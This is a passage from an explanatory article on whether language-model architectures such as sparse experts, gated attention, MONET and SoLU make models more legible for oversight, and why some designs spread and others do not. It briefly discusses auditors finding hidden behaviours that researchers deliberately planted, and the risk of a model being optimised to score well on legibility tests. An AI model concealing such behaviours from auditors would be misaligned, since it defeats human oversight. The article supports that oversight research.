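| Tiny experts (MONET) | 262,144 combinations per layer | Rows and columns determine which ones run | Deleting experts removed some programming languages | 4.1 billion | Slightly worse | Research models only |
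| Modules for labelled subjects | A small module per subject | Labels determine which weights can change | People knew where specialist knowledge was | 800 million | Unclear | Research models only |

No one has tested any design in the table on all four oversight tasks against an otherwise identical model without it. For example, we know that attention weights look cleaner with gated attention, but not whether an auditor would find more hidden behaviours.

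### Why some designs spread and others don't

Sparse experts are now common in open models. Some models include the parameter counts in their names, such as "35B-A3B", which means that about 3 billion of 35 billion parameters are active on each token. Gated attention is newer but already appears in Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a spare slot for the same purpose. The leading labs don't publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how common these features are in those models.

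Companies adopted these designs because they improve performance or save compute. A developer who adds a gate to lower the loss also gets cleaner attention weights. Weight sparsity would make the model more legible, but it would take more compute every time the model trains or runs, and there isn't yet good evidence that this legibility would prevent harm.

MONET and SoLU lost little or no performance and still didn't become standard, so lost performance isn't the only obstacle to adoption. The evidence for MONET comes from small models, and its routing saves little computation, while SoLU's designers came to doubt their legibility test. A developer choosing between two designs with similar performance would need convincing evidence that one of them makes oversight easier, and that evidence doesn't exist for most of the designs in the table.

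Developers could make some choices even now with very little downside, such as using one gate score per attention head or balancing experts over more varied batches. A developer who may want to remove a dangerous subject from a model later could start by labeling the training texts that cover it, since modular pretraining depends on those labels.

### Can we rely on legibility that nobody planned?

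Cammarata attributes the readable neurons in newer image models to changes that engineers made to help deep layers learn, so the readability was a side effect. Something similar may have happened in language models. Tigges and colleagues could describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has both gated neurons and sparse experts, so these popular designs at least don't rule out readable neurons.

But if developers choose designs only for performance, the next improvement could just as easily make models harder to read as easier. An obvious candidate is having models reason in vectors instead of words. testingthewaters expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to work on the labs' unpublished architectures, but perhaps only until fully recurrent designs become the norm. Growth alone could also make models harder to read, since inneratom-ai measured a rising number of neurons per token.

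When legibility is unplanned, a good legibility score is more likely to mean that people can read the model, because training hasn't optimised the model to score well. SoLU lacked this advantage because its design directly rewarded the strong activations that its legibility test examined. Developers can keep the advantage if they measure legibility without training on the measurement.

Developers could run such measurements whenever they consider changing an architecture. They would train models with and without the change to the same loss, then compare how accurately written descriptions predict the effect of switching neurons off, and how often an auditor finds behaviours that the researchers planted. They would have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a design's benefits can change with scale, as they did in Wang's experiments with attention.
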